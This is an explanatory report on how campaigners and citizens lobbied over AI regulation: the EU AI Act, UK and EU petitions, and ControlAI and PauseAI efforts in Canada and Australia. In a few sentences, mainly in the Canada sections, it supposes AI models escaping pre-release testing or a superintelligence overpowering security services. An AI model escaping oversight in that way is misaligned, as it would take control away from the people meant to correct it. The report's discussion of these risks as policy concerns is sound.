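Using interviews with Commission officials, Dür and colleagues scored 1,043 lobbyists' positions on 112 disputes over laws proposed between 2008 and 2010. Citizen groups gained in 65% of cases and lost in 12%, while business gained in 39% and lost in 44%. Business did worse because the Commission mostly proposes regulation and most of its proposals pass, so companies that prefer no regulation start at a disadvantage.

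Business did much better where the Parliament had only a right to be consulted. Business scored about +24 on average in those cases, compared with −3 where the Parliament had equal power with the Council, as it did over the AI Act. Business also did better when lobbyists largely agreed with each other. General-purpose AI was highly contested, so the companies were in a weak position on both counts.

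These results are encouraging for campaigners, but they have limits. Dür and colleagues measured whether lobbyists got what they wanted, which might have happened without their lobbying. They also left out disputes that business had kept off the agenda. The "citizen groups" in their data are organisations prominent enough for a Commission official to remember, usually ones that work across Europe, rather than individuals writing letters.

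### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

For *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, Mahoney (2007) interviewed 149 lobbyists in Washington and Brussels about 47 randomly chosen issues. One side, more often wealthy business, tended to win outright in Washington, while more lobbyists in Brussels got part of what they wanted. Mahoney's explanation was that American politicians need private money to win elections, and that commissioners and most ministers in the Council do not need it in the same way.

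The AI Act fits the Brussels pattern well, because several sides got something they wanted. Mistral got lighter rules for open models, OpenAI avoided the high-risk label, and the Future of Life Institute got duties imposed on the most powerful systems. The proposed US ban on state AI laws fits the Washington pattern only in part. One side won outright when the Senate removed the ban in 2025, but the technology companies that wanted it lost.

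Woll (2012) thinks Mahoney's list of causes misses a deeper one: American rules, especially in the Senate, let even a minority win a legislative battle without offering a compromise. In Brussels, a lobbyist can rarely kill a proposal. According to the Batten School's *Politico quotes Professor Mahoney on EU Lobbying*, Mahoney has said American lobbyists who move to Brussels soon adapt to a slower, more consensual style.

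But Mahoney found that the issue mattered much more than whether the lobbying was in Washington or Brussels. A small technical dispute in Washington may resemble one in Brussels more than it resembles an American fight over health care. Mahoney and Dür's team disagree about which groups succeed. According to Dür and colleagues, her later book, *Brussels Versus the Beltway*, found that the type of group made no difference to success. Mahoney and Dür's team measured success differently and studied different years, so they may disagree less than it seems.

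Volunteers who oppose a bill in the US can reasonably ask a senator to stop it, but those in the EU usually do better to ask early for a change of wording.

### Why a few MEPs mattered so much

The Parliament approved its version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, and the final Act in March 2024 by 523 to 46, so a voter who changed one MEP's vote would not have changed either result. A few MEPs decided what the rest would vote on. Benifei and Tudorache wrote the drafts, chose which compromises to offer and led the trilogue team. Each of the other groups appointed a "shadow rapporteur", such as Voss, to negotiate with them.

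Assistants also did much of the writing. One told Schyns that successful lobbyists realise "it is more productive to meet with the assistant". The assistant added that a company like Microsoft meets people regularly for years, so it already has a connection when a law arrives. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Google had the most, with 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18. Staff at civil society groups told Schyns they found the Parliament more receptive than the Council.

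Few EU voters could vote for or against either of the two rapporteurs. Only people in north-western Italy could vote for Benifei by name, and Romanians could vote for Tudorache only as part of a list. An ordinary MEP can still pass a proposal to the shadow rapporteur from the same political group, or sign an amendment. A voter in Lyon could reasonably ask a French MEP to do either, but would need to ask before the committee settles its text.

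### Lobbying a national government

A voter might do better to approach national politicians first. EU voters probably hold national parties to account more than individual MEPs, as *David and Goliath* (2019) notes, and national governments vote in the Council and need voters' support to be re-elected.

German Greens had an unusually clear opportunity to influence the Act in November 2023. Green MEPs already wanted strict rules for general-purpose AI, so their voters had little to gain by writing to them. But Habeck, the economy minister, was also a Green, and his government was trying to take those rules out of the Act. A few hundred letters from party members, sent through Green members of the German parliament, would have reached someone who could change the result, though they might not have persuaded him.

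In some countries, voters can act through the national parliament. Danish ministers need a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they negotiate important matters in the Council, so a Danish voter can ask a committee member to raise AI at that point. Voters in small countries also get a chance when their government holds the Council presidency, though this happens only about once every 14 years. Cyprus, with about a million people, led the Council's negotiations on the 2026 amendments.

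But the Council is harder to follow than the Parliament, because governments' representatives there don't have to declare whom they meet. Earlier research by Corporate Europe Observatory found that business lobbyists outnumbered trade unions and campaign groups by 13 to 1. Besides having access to governments, Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave them hope of a European rival to OpenAI. Voters who fear AI can't offer anything similar in their letters, so they would have to convince ministers that ignoring the subject could lose them votes.

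### What volunteers contributed

The lobbying records and studies above contain no evidence that volunteers changed the Act's text. They record the work of companies, trade associations, governments, academics and professional campaigners.

Most of these records would have missed volunteers, because they count meetings with organisations and not letters from citizens. But volunteers worried about advanced AI also got involved late. PauseAI began in 2023, when the Commission and the Council had already settled their positions and the Parliament was close to settling its own. MEPs were working on the amendments when PauseAI held its Brussels conference in February 2026, but its demonstrators asked for a treaty, which was not under discussion.

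The Commission counted 1,215 responses to its early consultation on the white paper, including 406 from individuals and 352 from companies and business associations. The count doesn't show whether any of the individuals' responses affected the text of the Act.

LAION, a German non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, came closer to influencing the text, though from the other side of the debate. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* mentions that it lobbied for open-source AI in 2023, and the final Act treats open models more lightly. But Macron wanted the same thing, and his government had a vote in the Council. LAION's members also built AI datasets and models, so they could tell MEPs how a clause would affect their work, which most people who fear AI can't do.

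Only the Commission decides whether to propose another change to the Act, although citizens can formally ask it to through a European Citizens' Initiative. Until it does, outsiders have a better chance of influence through the review of the code. A volunteer who works as a software tester could apply to contribute as an independent expert, and one without technical knowledge could ask their government what provisions it wants the code to include on systems that companies never release.

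## Parliamentary petitions and the European Citizens' Initiative

Signing a petition takes about a minute and doesn't need an MP's help. If enough people sign, the British government replies in writing to a parliamentary petition, and the European Commission has to explain what it will do about a European Citizens' Initiative, but neither has to agree to what the signatories ask.

### How British e-petitions work

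Any British citizen or UK resident can start or sign a petition on Parliament's website. UK Parliament's *How petitions work* explains that the creator first finds five supporters, and staff check the text before opening the petition to the public. The petition normally stays open for six months. The government publishes a reply if it reaches 10,000 signatures.

When a petition reaches 100,000 signatures, the Petitions Committee considers it for a debate in Westminster Hall, without a vote. The committee of 11 MPs, set up in 2015, usually grants the debate unless the Commons has recently debated the subject or soon will.

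The committee can also send back a reply it thinks inadequate. On 17 November 2026 it considered eight replies and asked the government to revise two, according to UK Parliament's *Decisions of the Petitions Committee 17 November 2026* (2026).

Staff reject vague requests. They turned down a petition for a debate on a general AI law because its creator hadn't explained what the law should do. They also rejected as unclear the UK Parliament petition *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*, whose creator wanted Britain to start "an international coalition".

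### AI petitions in 2025 and 2026

The four AI petitions that appear to have drawn the most signatures in these two years concern data centres and creative work. *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* (Pownall) calls for ministers to examine the effects on wildlife, water and energy, while *Ban the construction of new AI data centres* (Lidstone) calls for construction to stop. *Ban the use of AI for image, video and audio creation* (Martienssen, 2025) aimed to protect creative jobs and prevent misinformation. *Protect creators' rights* (UK Parliament) called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, much as Baroness Kidron had in the Lords.

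Petitions about controlling AI itself have done far worse. Asplen-Taylor's *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* asked ministers to back Lord Holmes's bill. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* called for an international agreement, and Birkett's *Ban AI until there is an international framework for its use* (2025) called for a ban until such a framework existed.

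| What the petitioner wanted | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on AI data centres | 28,882 by 22 November 2026 | The government owed a reply but had not yet published one |
| Disclosure of training data | 14,048 when it closed | Ministers promised more work on transparency, but no legal duty |
| Ban on AI images, video and audio | 13,960 by June 2026 | Ministers had no plans for a ban |
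| Ban on new AI data centres | Over 10,000 by November 2026 | Ministers replied, and the committee did not ask them to revise the reply |
| Ban on AI until there is an international framework | 243 when it closed | Nothing |
| Global ban on superintelligence | 63 by June 2026 | No reply due at that number |
| Support for Lord Holmes's bill | 36 by June 2026 | No reply due at that number |

None of the first four petitions reached the 100,000 signatures needed to be considered for a debate. The government's replies on training data and AI images mostly described existing law and work already under way. In its reply to Martienssen, the government mentioned a planned ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, but it had already announced that ban.

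Small petitions are more typical. Of ten AI petitions on a June 2026 list drawn from UK Parliament, nine had fewer than 260 signatures, though some were still open. Woolley's was also still open, with 63 signatures and three months left at the last available count. That September, Stan reported, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham for much the same thing.

These petitions don't prove that the public is indifferent, because private individuals seem to have started them without a large organisation behind them. ControlAI's supporters had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians by May 2026. If that many people had signed one petition, the government would have had to reply to it.

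But the reply might not have been worth the effort. At a minute each, 10,000 signatures take about 167 hours. Ruth, the invented chemistry teacher, can probably get a similar statement of policy by asking her MP to forward one letter to a minister. The answer to a petition is public, though, and the committee can demand a better one.

Constituents can also get a debate more easily through an MP than through a petition, because a backbencher can apply for one without a petition. Almost three million people signed a petition against digital identity cards, and MPs debated it on 8 December 2025, according to UK Parliament (2025). Iqbal Mohamed opened the AI safety debate two days later, according to Parallel Parliament.

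### Whether petitions change policy

Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts tracked about 20,000 petitions on an earlier British government website and 1,800 on the White House's. Over 99% of the British petitions failed to reach 10,000 signatures, and about 0.1% reached 100,000. New signatures usually slowed within a day or two of a petition's launch.

Recent AI petitions only partly fit this pattern. Pownall's passed 10,000 signatures in three days, but Lidstone's had only 4,115 after roughly a month and reached 10,000 later. AI was in the news throughout that autumn, which may have helped Lidstone's petition gain the later signatures.

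Those figures measure popularity, and a popular petition can still have no effect. In April 2026 the UK Parliament listed 282 petitions with a government response, but nobody seems to have counted how many led to a change in policy. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because people sign petitions about subjects already in the news, and the news coverage could have caused the policy change instead.

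The digital identity petition illustrates the problem. The government stuck to its plan in its reply, but in January 2026 it dropped the requirement for workers to prove their right to work with a digital identity. The three million signatures may have helped, but ministers also faced opposition from MPs and in opinion polls.

The clearest British success is probably the petition for more research into brain tumours, which the Hansard Society calls a breakthrough in its podcast on the Petitions Committee's first ten years. About 120,000 people signed it in 2015 and 2016. The committee held an inquiry rather than just a debate, and in 2018 the government announced £40 million for research. By then Tessa Jowell, a former cabinet minister who was dying of brain cancer, had also campaigned for it. Unlike brain tumour research, which hardly anyone opposes, a law restricting AI companies has powerful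 opponents.

### How a European Citizens' Initiative works

In the EU, where the Commission has the sole right to propose most laws, citizens can formally ask it to use that right through a European Citizens' Initiative:

1. Registration: seven EU citizens living in seven different member states submit their request. The Commission checks that it has the power to propose what they want. In July 2026 it considered two requests together, and European Commission news records that it registered one and refused the other.
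2. Collection: the organisers have six months to start collecting signatures and then 12 months to get one million from EU citizens.
3. National minimums: the initiative must also reach a minimum number of signatures in at least seven countries. Each country's minimum is its number of MEPs multiplied by the size of the European Parliament, so Germany's is now 96 × 720 = 69,120 and Malta's is 6 × 720 = 4,320.
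4. Verification: national authorities check the signatures.
5. Hearing: the organisers meet the Commission and present their case at a public hearing in the European Parliament.
6. Reply: within six months of receiving the verified initiative, the Commission has to announce what it will do and give its reasons. It does not have to propose a law.

The European Commission had registered 128 initiatives by March 2026, according to heise online's *Citizen initiative for European social network takes first step*. Fourteen of them, or about 11%, had qualified for a reply, although some of the others were still collecting signatures.

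### Reclaim Your Face

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of digital rights groups, used an initiative to seek a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as cameras that identify everyone who crosses a public square. The coalition registered the initiative in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and had until August 2022 to collect signatures because the EU extended deadlines during the pandemic.

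The Reclaim Your Face initiative gathered almost 80,000 signatures, 8% of what it needed. Nearly 30,000 came from Germany, less than half the German minimum at the time. In *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the campaign explains that it refused to use targeted advertising on social media, which all six successful initiatives up to then had used. It trained over 80 volunteers, some of whom collected signatures on paper in streets and universities. Because the initiative fell short, the organisers had no right to a hearing or a reply.

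The coalition had more success with meetings. In May 2022, after its representatives met Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs for the AI Act, he announced that he would propose a more comprehensive ban on identifying people remotely in public places. Reclaim Your Face partly credited the 71,000 people who had signed by then. They may have helped, but professional advocates did much of the work, 53 organisations had also sent an open letter, and the EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban the year before.

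The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public, but the final AI Act lets police use it for some purposes, such as finding missing people or stopping a terrorist attack. In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), Ella Jakubowska calls the bans "full of holes". She still saw them as a useful precedent, because the EU had accepted that some uses of AI should be illegal.

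The signatures mattered, if at all, because a law on the subject was already in progress and the coalition could mention them to the people writing it. A million signatures can achieve less when no such law is in progress.

### A million signatures for video games

Stop Destroying Videogames called for a law to keep games playable after publishers stop supporting them. Its organisers submitted 1,294,188 verified signatures in January 2026, having reached the minimum number of signatures in 24 countries, according to the European Commission (2026). They had a parliamentary hearing in April, and MEPs debated the subject in May.

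On 16 June the Commission refused to propose the law, citing publishers' intellectual property rights. It promised instead to start talks with publishers and consumer groups on a voluntary code of conduct by the end of the year (European Commission, *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative*, 2026). In *Stop Killing Videogames*, Rodriguez-Amat (2026) notes that the British government had also refused to change the law in response to a similar petition. He thinks the initiative could still affect the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission is preparing.

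In California, where legislators can introduce bills themselves, a similar proposal had become a bill, which a state senate committee approved later that June.

Some initiatives lead to laws, though slowly. Right2Water, the first to qualify, got its reply in 2014, and in 2020 the EU passed a directive that partly met its demands.

### Initiatives on advanced AI

No registered initiative appears to seek a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence. In March 2026, Ballarin's *Reclaim the Future* proposed an initiative on public, non-profit AI and a fund for workers who lose their jobs to automation. The Commission registered another in October, for a European digital space with its own AI governance.

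PauseAI's demand for a treaty might be eligible for a European Citizens' Initiative, since the Commission has registered one that concerns an international agreement, calling for the suspension of the EU's association agreement with Israel. But an initiative needs a million signatures, and about 100 people joined PauseAI's demonstration in Brussels. Reclaim Your Face had the support of 76 organisations and collected less than a tenth of the signatures it needed.

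### Petitions to the European Parliament

Any EU citizen or resident can individually petition the European Parliament about a matter that affects them directly and falls within the EU's responsibilities. The Parliament's Committee on Petitions decides whether the petition is admissible. It can then ask the Commission for an answer, invite the petitioner to a public meeting or pass the matter to another committee, but it can't make the Commission propose a law.

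Petitions suit complaints about existing law better than demands for new law. A volunteer in Lyon who thought the Commission was failing to enforce the AI Act against a particular developer could petition and might get a written explanation. A petition would be less useful to someone who wanted the EU to negotiate a pause.

### Petitions to Congress

The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, but Congress, unlike the Canadian and Australian parliaments, has no official e-petition system. Members can formally present a petition, but no number of signatures obliges Congress to reply or hold a debate. The White House ran a website that promised replies to popular petitions, but the site closed in January 2021.

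In the US, private services offer a substitute for official petitions. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an open letter asking members of Congress to back the Sanders and Casar bill, had 1,893 signatures in autumn 2026. Resistbot delivers such letters to each signer's representative and senators, so the offices receive something much like a mass email campaign.

### Using signatures to ask for a meeting

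A petition can involve far more people than any MP could meet. But an MP can't learn from a signature why someone is worried, and the signer can't answer the MP's objections. Parliament's website emails signers when the government replies, and usually nothing more happens after that. In a meeting, a constituent can explain her concerns and answer objections, and she can write again later to ask what her MP has done.

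Ruth can still use other people's signatures to get that meeting. The page for each open petition links to a map of signatures by constituency. The 28,882 signatures on Pownall's petition average about 44 for each of the 650 constituencies. If Ruth's constituency had 90, she could tell her MP that this was about twice the average and ask to discuss it. MPs often mention such numbers in petition debates.

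The map shows how many people signed but doesn't name them, so Ruth can't invite the other signers to join her. She would have to find two or three local people herself, as the volunteers in Oxford did. She also shouldn't present signatures about water and wildlife as support for testing AI models.

Petitions closer to her request have too few signatures to help. According to Asplen-Taylor (2026), the petition supporting Lord Holmes's bill at one point had 32 signatures from 30 constituencies, so almost no MP could have found more than one local signer. A petition on testing models would need about 6,500 signatures to average ten per constituency.

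## AI safety lobbying in Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia inherited the British parliamentary system. ControlAI ran one of its fastest campaigns in Canada, which still had no law on the most powerful AI models in December 2026. Australia had promised such a law by then, but ControlAI has reported no briefings there.

### How the two parliaments differ from Westminster

The resident figures in the table are rough and based on recent population estimates.

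| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the lower house | 650 | 343 | 150 |
| Residents per member | About 107,000 | About 120,000 | About 185,000 |
| How people vote for them | Choose one candidate; voting is optional | Choose one candidate; voting is optional | Rank every candidate; voting is compulsory |
| Second chamber | Appointed peers, who can delay most bills by about a year | 105 appointed senators, who can reject almost any bill but rarely do | 76 elected senators, who can block any bill and sometimes do |
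| What an online petition needs for a government reply | 10,000 signatures | An MP's sponsorship and 500 signatures | One signature |

Canadian MPs rebel even less often than British ones. A party's leader, or someone the party appoints, must endorse each of its candidates, so an MP who defies the leader may not be able to stand for the party again. But Canadian backbenchers can more easily get a vote on their own bills. MPs draw lots for the order of these bills, and one that reaches the front of the queue normally gets two hours of debate and a vote, which most backbench bills at Westminster never get.

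The prime minister in effect chooses Canada's senators, who can serve until they are 75. Most now sit in groups that don't tell them how to vote. Canada has no equivalent of the Parliament Acts, which let British MPs override the House of Lords, and in 1991 a tied vote in the Senate defeated a government bill on abortion. Senators rarely defeat government bills, because nobody elected them. Unlike peers, they represent provinces and territories, so a volunteer in Winnipeg can reasonably treat Manitoba's six senators as her own.

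To start an online petition, a Canadian needs five supporters and an MP willing to sponsor it. If 500 people sign and an MP presents it, the government has 45 days to reply. The sponsor doesn't have to agree with the petition, so this is a fairly easy first request to make of an MP.

Voting is compulsory in Australia, so about nine in ten registered voters take part in elections. Parties therefore gain less from rousing their own supporters and more from winning over undecided voters. Preferential voting also makes it safer to support a candidate with an unusual cause, because if that candidate is eliminated, the vote passes to the voter's next choice. Ten independents won seats in the House of Representatives in 2025.

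Candidates for Labor, Australia's governing party, pledge to vote as the party's MPs and senators collectively decide, and the party can suspend or expel those who don't. In June 2024 Senator Fatima Payman voted against Labor's position on recognising a Palestinian state. Labor suspended her indefinitely after she said she would do it again, and she left the party within days. A volunteer who persuades a Labor backbencher about AI risk should probably ask them to argue the case in the party's private meetings rather than vote against the party.

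Australia's Labor government can't pass laws alone, because senators are elected by proportional representation and usually no party wins a Senate majority. After the 2025 election and one defection, Labor had 29 senators and the Greens had 10, together exactly the 39 votes needed to pass a bill. If the Greens refuse, the government needs the conservative opposition or nearly every other senator. British peers usually give way when MPs insist, but Australian senators have less reason to because they are elected.

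### Canada's lost AI bill

Canada tried to regulate AI earlier than Britain or Australia. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The Act would have imposed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but left the government to define "high-impact" later, which critics thought far too vague. In late 2023 ministers proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

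A committee of MPs was still reviewing the bill on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and the governor general, at his request, ended the parliamentary session. All the government's unfinished bills lapsed as a result. Disputes over the Act's text had helped delay it, but Trudeau's political troubles had nothing to do with AI, so neither campaigners nor companies can claim to have defeated it.

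Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon did not bring the Act back, and said in 2025 that he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

The government's next bill, C-34, was narrower. Introduced on 10 June 2026, it would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it a good first step whose effect would depend on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). A duty towards chatbot users would do little about a model that escapes from a test before its release.

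AI Governance and Safety Canada works mainly through submissions and testimony. PauseAI has a much smaller public record in Canada, and no hearing, signature or policy change there appears to be traceable to its volunteers.

### One employee and 120 legislators

ControlAI's Canadian campaign relies on Samuel Buteau, a researcher who previously worked with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. lgonza and a co-author report that one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months. ControlAI puts the number at more than 120 in just over nine months, or over a quarter of all Canadian MPs and senators. ControlAI's figure works out to about 13 a month, roughly four times the rate per employee in Britain, though the British staff also worked on debates and amendments.

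Outsiders can check some of these numbers because Canada requires paid lobbyists to report arranged meetings with MPs and senators every month in a public register. ControlAI says Buteau alone briefed 34 legislators in February 2026, more than any other non-profit's whole team. Volunteers don't have to register, so the register doesn't show how much constituents contributed. Britain has no such record of backbenchers' meetings.

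In 2026, ControlAI launched a Canadian statement backed by more than 30 MPs and senators, days before the government published its national AI strategy (AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*). Its supporters want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. This goes further than the British statement, which calls only for regulation.

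ControlAI's list of supporters names 12 individuals: four Conservative MPs, three Liberal MPs, one independent MP and four senators. The MP Martin Champoux also signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec and won 22 seats in 2025. The Bloc therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

Party discipline helped ControlAI in Canada, where the Bloc's decision brought in about 20 MPs at once. In Britain, ControlAI's staff had to win almost every signature separately. A collective signature is weaker evidence of each MP's own opinion, and some may never have thought much about superintelligence. But the Bloc could probably get all its MPs to vote for an AI bill, while MPs who signed individually might not all support one.

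Outside the Bloc, the 12 supporters are about a tenth of the people ControlAI briefed, compared with nearly half in Britain. Much of the difference may be because the wording is tougher and the campaign is new. All three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, used to be cabinet ministers, so they probably have less to lose than a backbencher hoping for a first promotion.

ControlAI also offers Canadians a tool for emailing their MPs and invites them to join local chapters. It doesn't appear to have published how many Canadian emails it has generated, or whether any supporter signed because of them.

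### The parliamentary hearings on superintelligence

Canada's House of Commons ethics committee, which also covers privacy, spent more time on superintelligence than any British committee had before the autumn of 2026. Its chair is always an opposition MP, currently the Conservative John Brassard. The table lists witnesses at five of its meetings. It draws on the committee's *Evidence* (2025), later transcripts and, for the 2 February meeting, openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary records.

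| Date | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop superintelligence, and Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer |
| 1 December 2025 | Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company |
| 26 January 2026 | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada |
| 2 February 2026 | Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne |
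| 5 February 2026 | Evan Solomon, the AI minister |

Leahy asked for an international agreement that would also restrict the steps towards superintelligence, such as AI that improves itself. He wanted Canada to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence there, because such a system could overpower even the country's security services (Canadian House of Commons transcript). Tessari L'Allié asked for nationwide public hearings on AI and argued that acting at home would strengthen Canada's position in international negotiations (House of Commons).

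Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wrote that the group's work "led to" these hearings. The dates make that doubtful for the ethics committee's study as a whole. The committee agreed to the study on 17 September 2025, in a motion that covered AI, its challenges and how to regulate it, without singling out superintelligence. If lgonza's nine months ended in May 2026, Buteau had been meeting legislators for only about a month at the time of the motion. Miotti's figures suggest that ControlAI had briefed only about 50 legislators in Canada and Germany combined by early 2026.

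ControlAI more plausibly influenced the choice of witnesses. The parties on a Canadian committee propose witnesses, and an MP who had just met Buteau would have had names to suggest. Alfour told MPs that he had helped found ControlAI, and Leahy later appeared before a Senate committee as its US director, according to the Senate of Canada. Because so many witnesses knew each other and broadly agreed, the MPs heard the case for prohibition in detail but had less chance to hear experts dispute it.

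Several other committees took up AI. ControlAI has testified to the House industry committee and to the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications. The human rights committee opened its study on 23 February 2026 with a focus on marginalised groups and work (Senate of Canada), so superintelligence was not its main subject. In April a witness told a Senate committee that Ottawa should ban superintelligence to protect democracy and prevent human extinction, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

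The industry committee held its last AI hearing on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. The Senate gave another committee until 31 December 2026 to finish its work on AI (Senate of Canada). As of early December, no committee in either chamber appears to have recommended a ban on superintelligence. If a House committee recommended a ban and asked for a response, the government would have 120 days to reply.

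### The Canadian government's answer

Ministers have not adopted the witnesses' main demand. When asked at a conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026 whether AI posed an existential risk, Solomon replied, "We take all the risks seriously," according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). He pointed to $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute and announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He also confirmed plans for a technology regulator, according to Nichols' *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026).

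Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, spoke on the same panel. He called estimates of a 10% chance of extinction a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public, and warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set rules that keep out competitors. Gomez has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but he is right that such percentages are personal judgements rather than measurements. A government may still reasonably act on them if the people making them know the technology well.

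Carney wants a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Solomon discussed an international safety organisation with other G7 ministers on 22 September (Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said the world needed to set one up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

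Carney's call for an AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board may not have resulted from ControlAI's lobbying, though ControlAI had asked Canada to lead internationally. Carney already knew the model because he had chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years. He first called for the new body in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when the heads of several AI companies were also calling for a slower pace. Such a body would also have no power to prohibit anything.

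### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. They would also have applied to general-purpose models. Husic lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election, and that August the government's economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, recommended pausing the plan.

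The Australian government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025. In the section *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry promised to rely on existing laws and add "targeted laws where needed". Ministers seem to have given more weight at that point to productivity and investment than to the public's worries or the campaigners' arguments.

The campaigners included Good Ancestors, a charity with paid staff that coordinates a network called Australians for AI Safety. The network published an open letter to Husic in 2023. Before the 2025 election it published another, which called for an AI safety institute and a law with mandatory guardrails. It also asked parties and candidates for their positions and published the answers as a scorecard. A scorecard could be unusually useful under preferential voting, because voters who rank several candidates need information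 about more than their first choice. Nobody appears to have measured whether this scorecard changed any votes.

### What PauseAI Australia's volunteers did

PauseAI's Australian operation is small, according to its volunteers' public log. They had 70 newsletter subscribers in January 2026 and sent 70 emails to policymakers in February. In April they emailed every Liberal MP and senator. They had also met three members of the Australian Capital Territory's legislature, which governs Canberra and has no vote on national law.

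Meetings with local politicians can still get ministers questioned about AI risk. After volunteers contacted Mark Parton, a member of the Canberra legislature, he asked a minister at a budget hearing about OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT Agent could help novices develop biological weapons. He could get an official answer on the record, but a territory government can do little about OpenAI.

The group says its emails and a question at a public meeting "prompted five politicians" to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. Signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In November 2025, a volunteer publicly asked David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, to sign, and he agreed.

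Pocock's case is good evidence because he said yes in front of an audience. He had already campaigned against deepfakes and may have been easy to persuade, but he probably wouldn't have signed that week without the question. The evidence for the other four is weaker, because the log doesn't include their names or any explanation of how the volunteers know that their emails made the difference. Even so, five signatures is a good result for such a small group, since ControlAI's far larger British email campaign won an estimated 5 to 10.

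Pocock may also be more useful than a typical British signatory because he has no party leader to obey and can question officials in Senate hearings. His vote can matter when Labor and the Greens disagree on a bill, but it seldom decides the outcome otherwise.

Volunteers also got Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, to agree publicly in February 2026 that AI development should have red lines. That was easier for him than signing a statement because he didn't have to say where the lines should be.

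The volunteers' petition to the Australian House of Representatives, EN7777, collected 168 signatures in September 2025. It called for a law requiring the most powerful new AI systems to pass independent safety evaluations, and for an international treaty to pause their development. Although a petition that small would have got no reply in Britain, Australia's industry minister answered this one in December. He declined to commit to either request and pointed to voluntary measures.

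### Who won the AI Safety Institute

The log lists the Australian AI Safety Institute as progress towards one of PauseAI's three main goals. The government announced the institute in late November 2025. PauseAI doesn't say outright that it caused the decision, and there are better explanations.

Australia had already joined other governments in supporting a network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Britain, the United States and Japan had institutes by then, Canada launched one that November, and Australia's lack of one was becoming awkward. Good Ancestors and other experts had also pressed for an institute well before PauseAI's recent activity. A summary of the article *'Bravo': Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* credits "years of advocacy" without singling out any group.

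The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said the institute would identify future risks so that the government could respond. Microsoft and the trade unions also spoke in favour of expert advice. The institute had no power over companies, so all of them could easily accept it. It also gave ministers something to offer on safety a week before they dropped the guardrails.

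The petition is another reason to doubt that PauseAI had much influence. It was the group's main formal request to the national parliament that year, but it didn't mention an institute, and the minister refused what it asked for. PauseAI's volunteers may have added slightly to the pressure experts had created, but the institute would almost certainly exist without them.

### The breach that changed Australian policy

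In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his department to coordinate new national standards. The standards would cover energy, copyright, education and workers' rights, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). He said that no government could "press pause" on AI and that his would not want to (PM Transcripts). Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation should reach parliament in early 2027.

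The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, accused Albanese of wrapping AI in bureaucracy, and the Greens senator David Shoebridge wanted an independent regulator (Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*). A week later ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. According to Fraser (2026), it included privacy, safety at work and "surveillance pricing", in which companies use personal data to set prices. None of these priorities was about losing control of AI.

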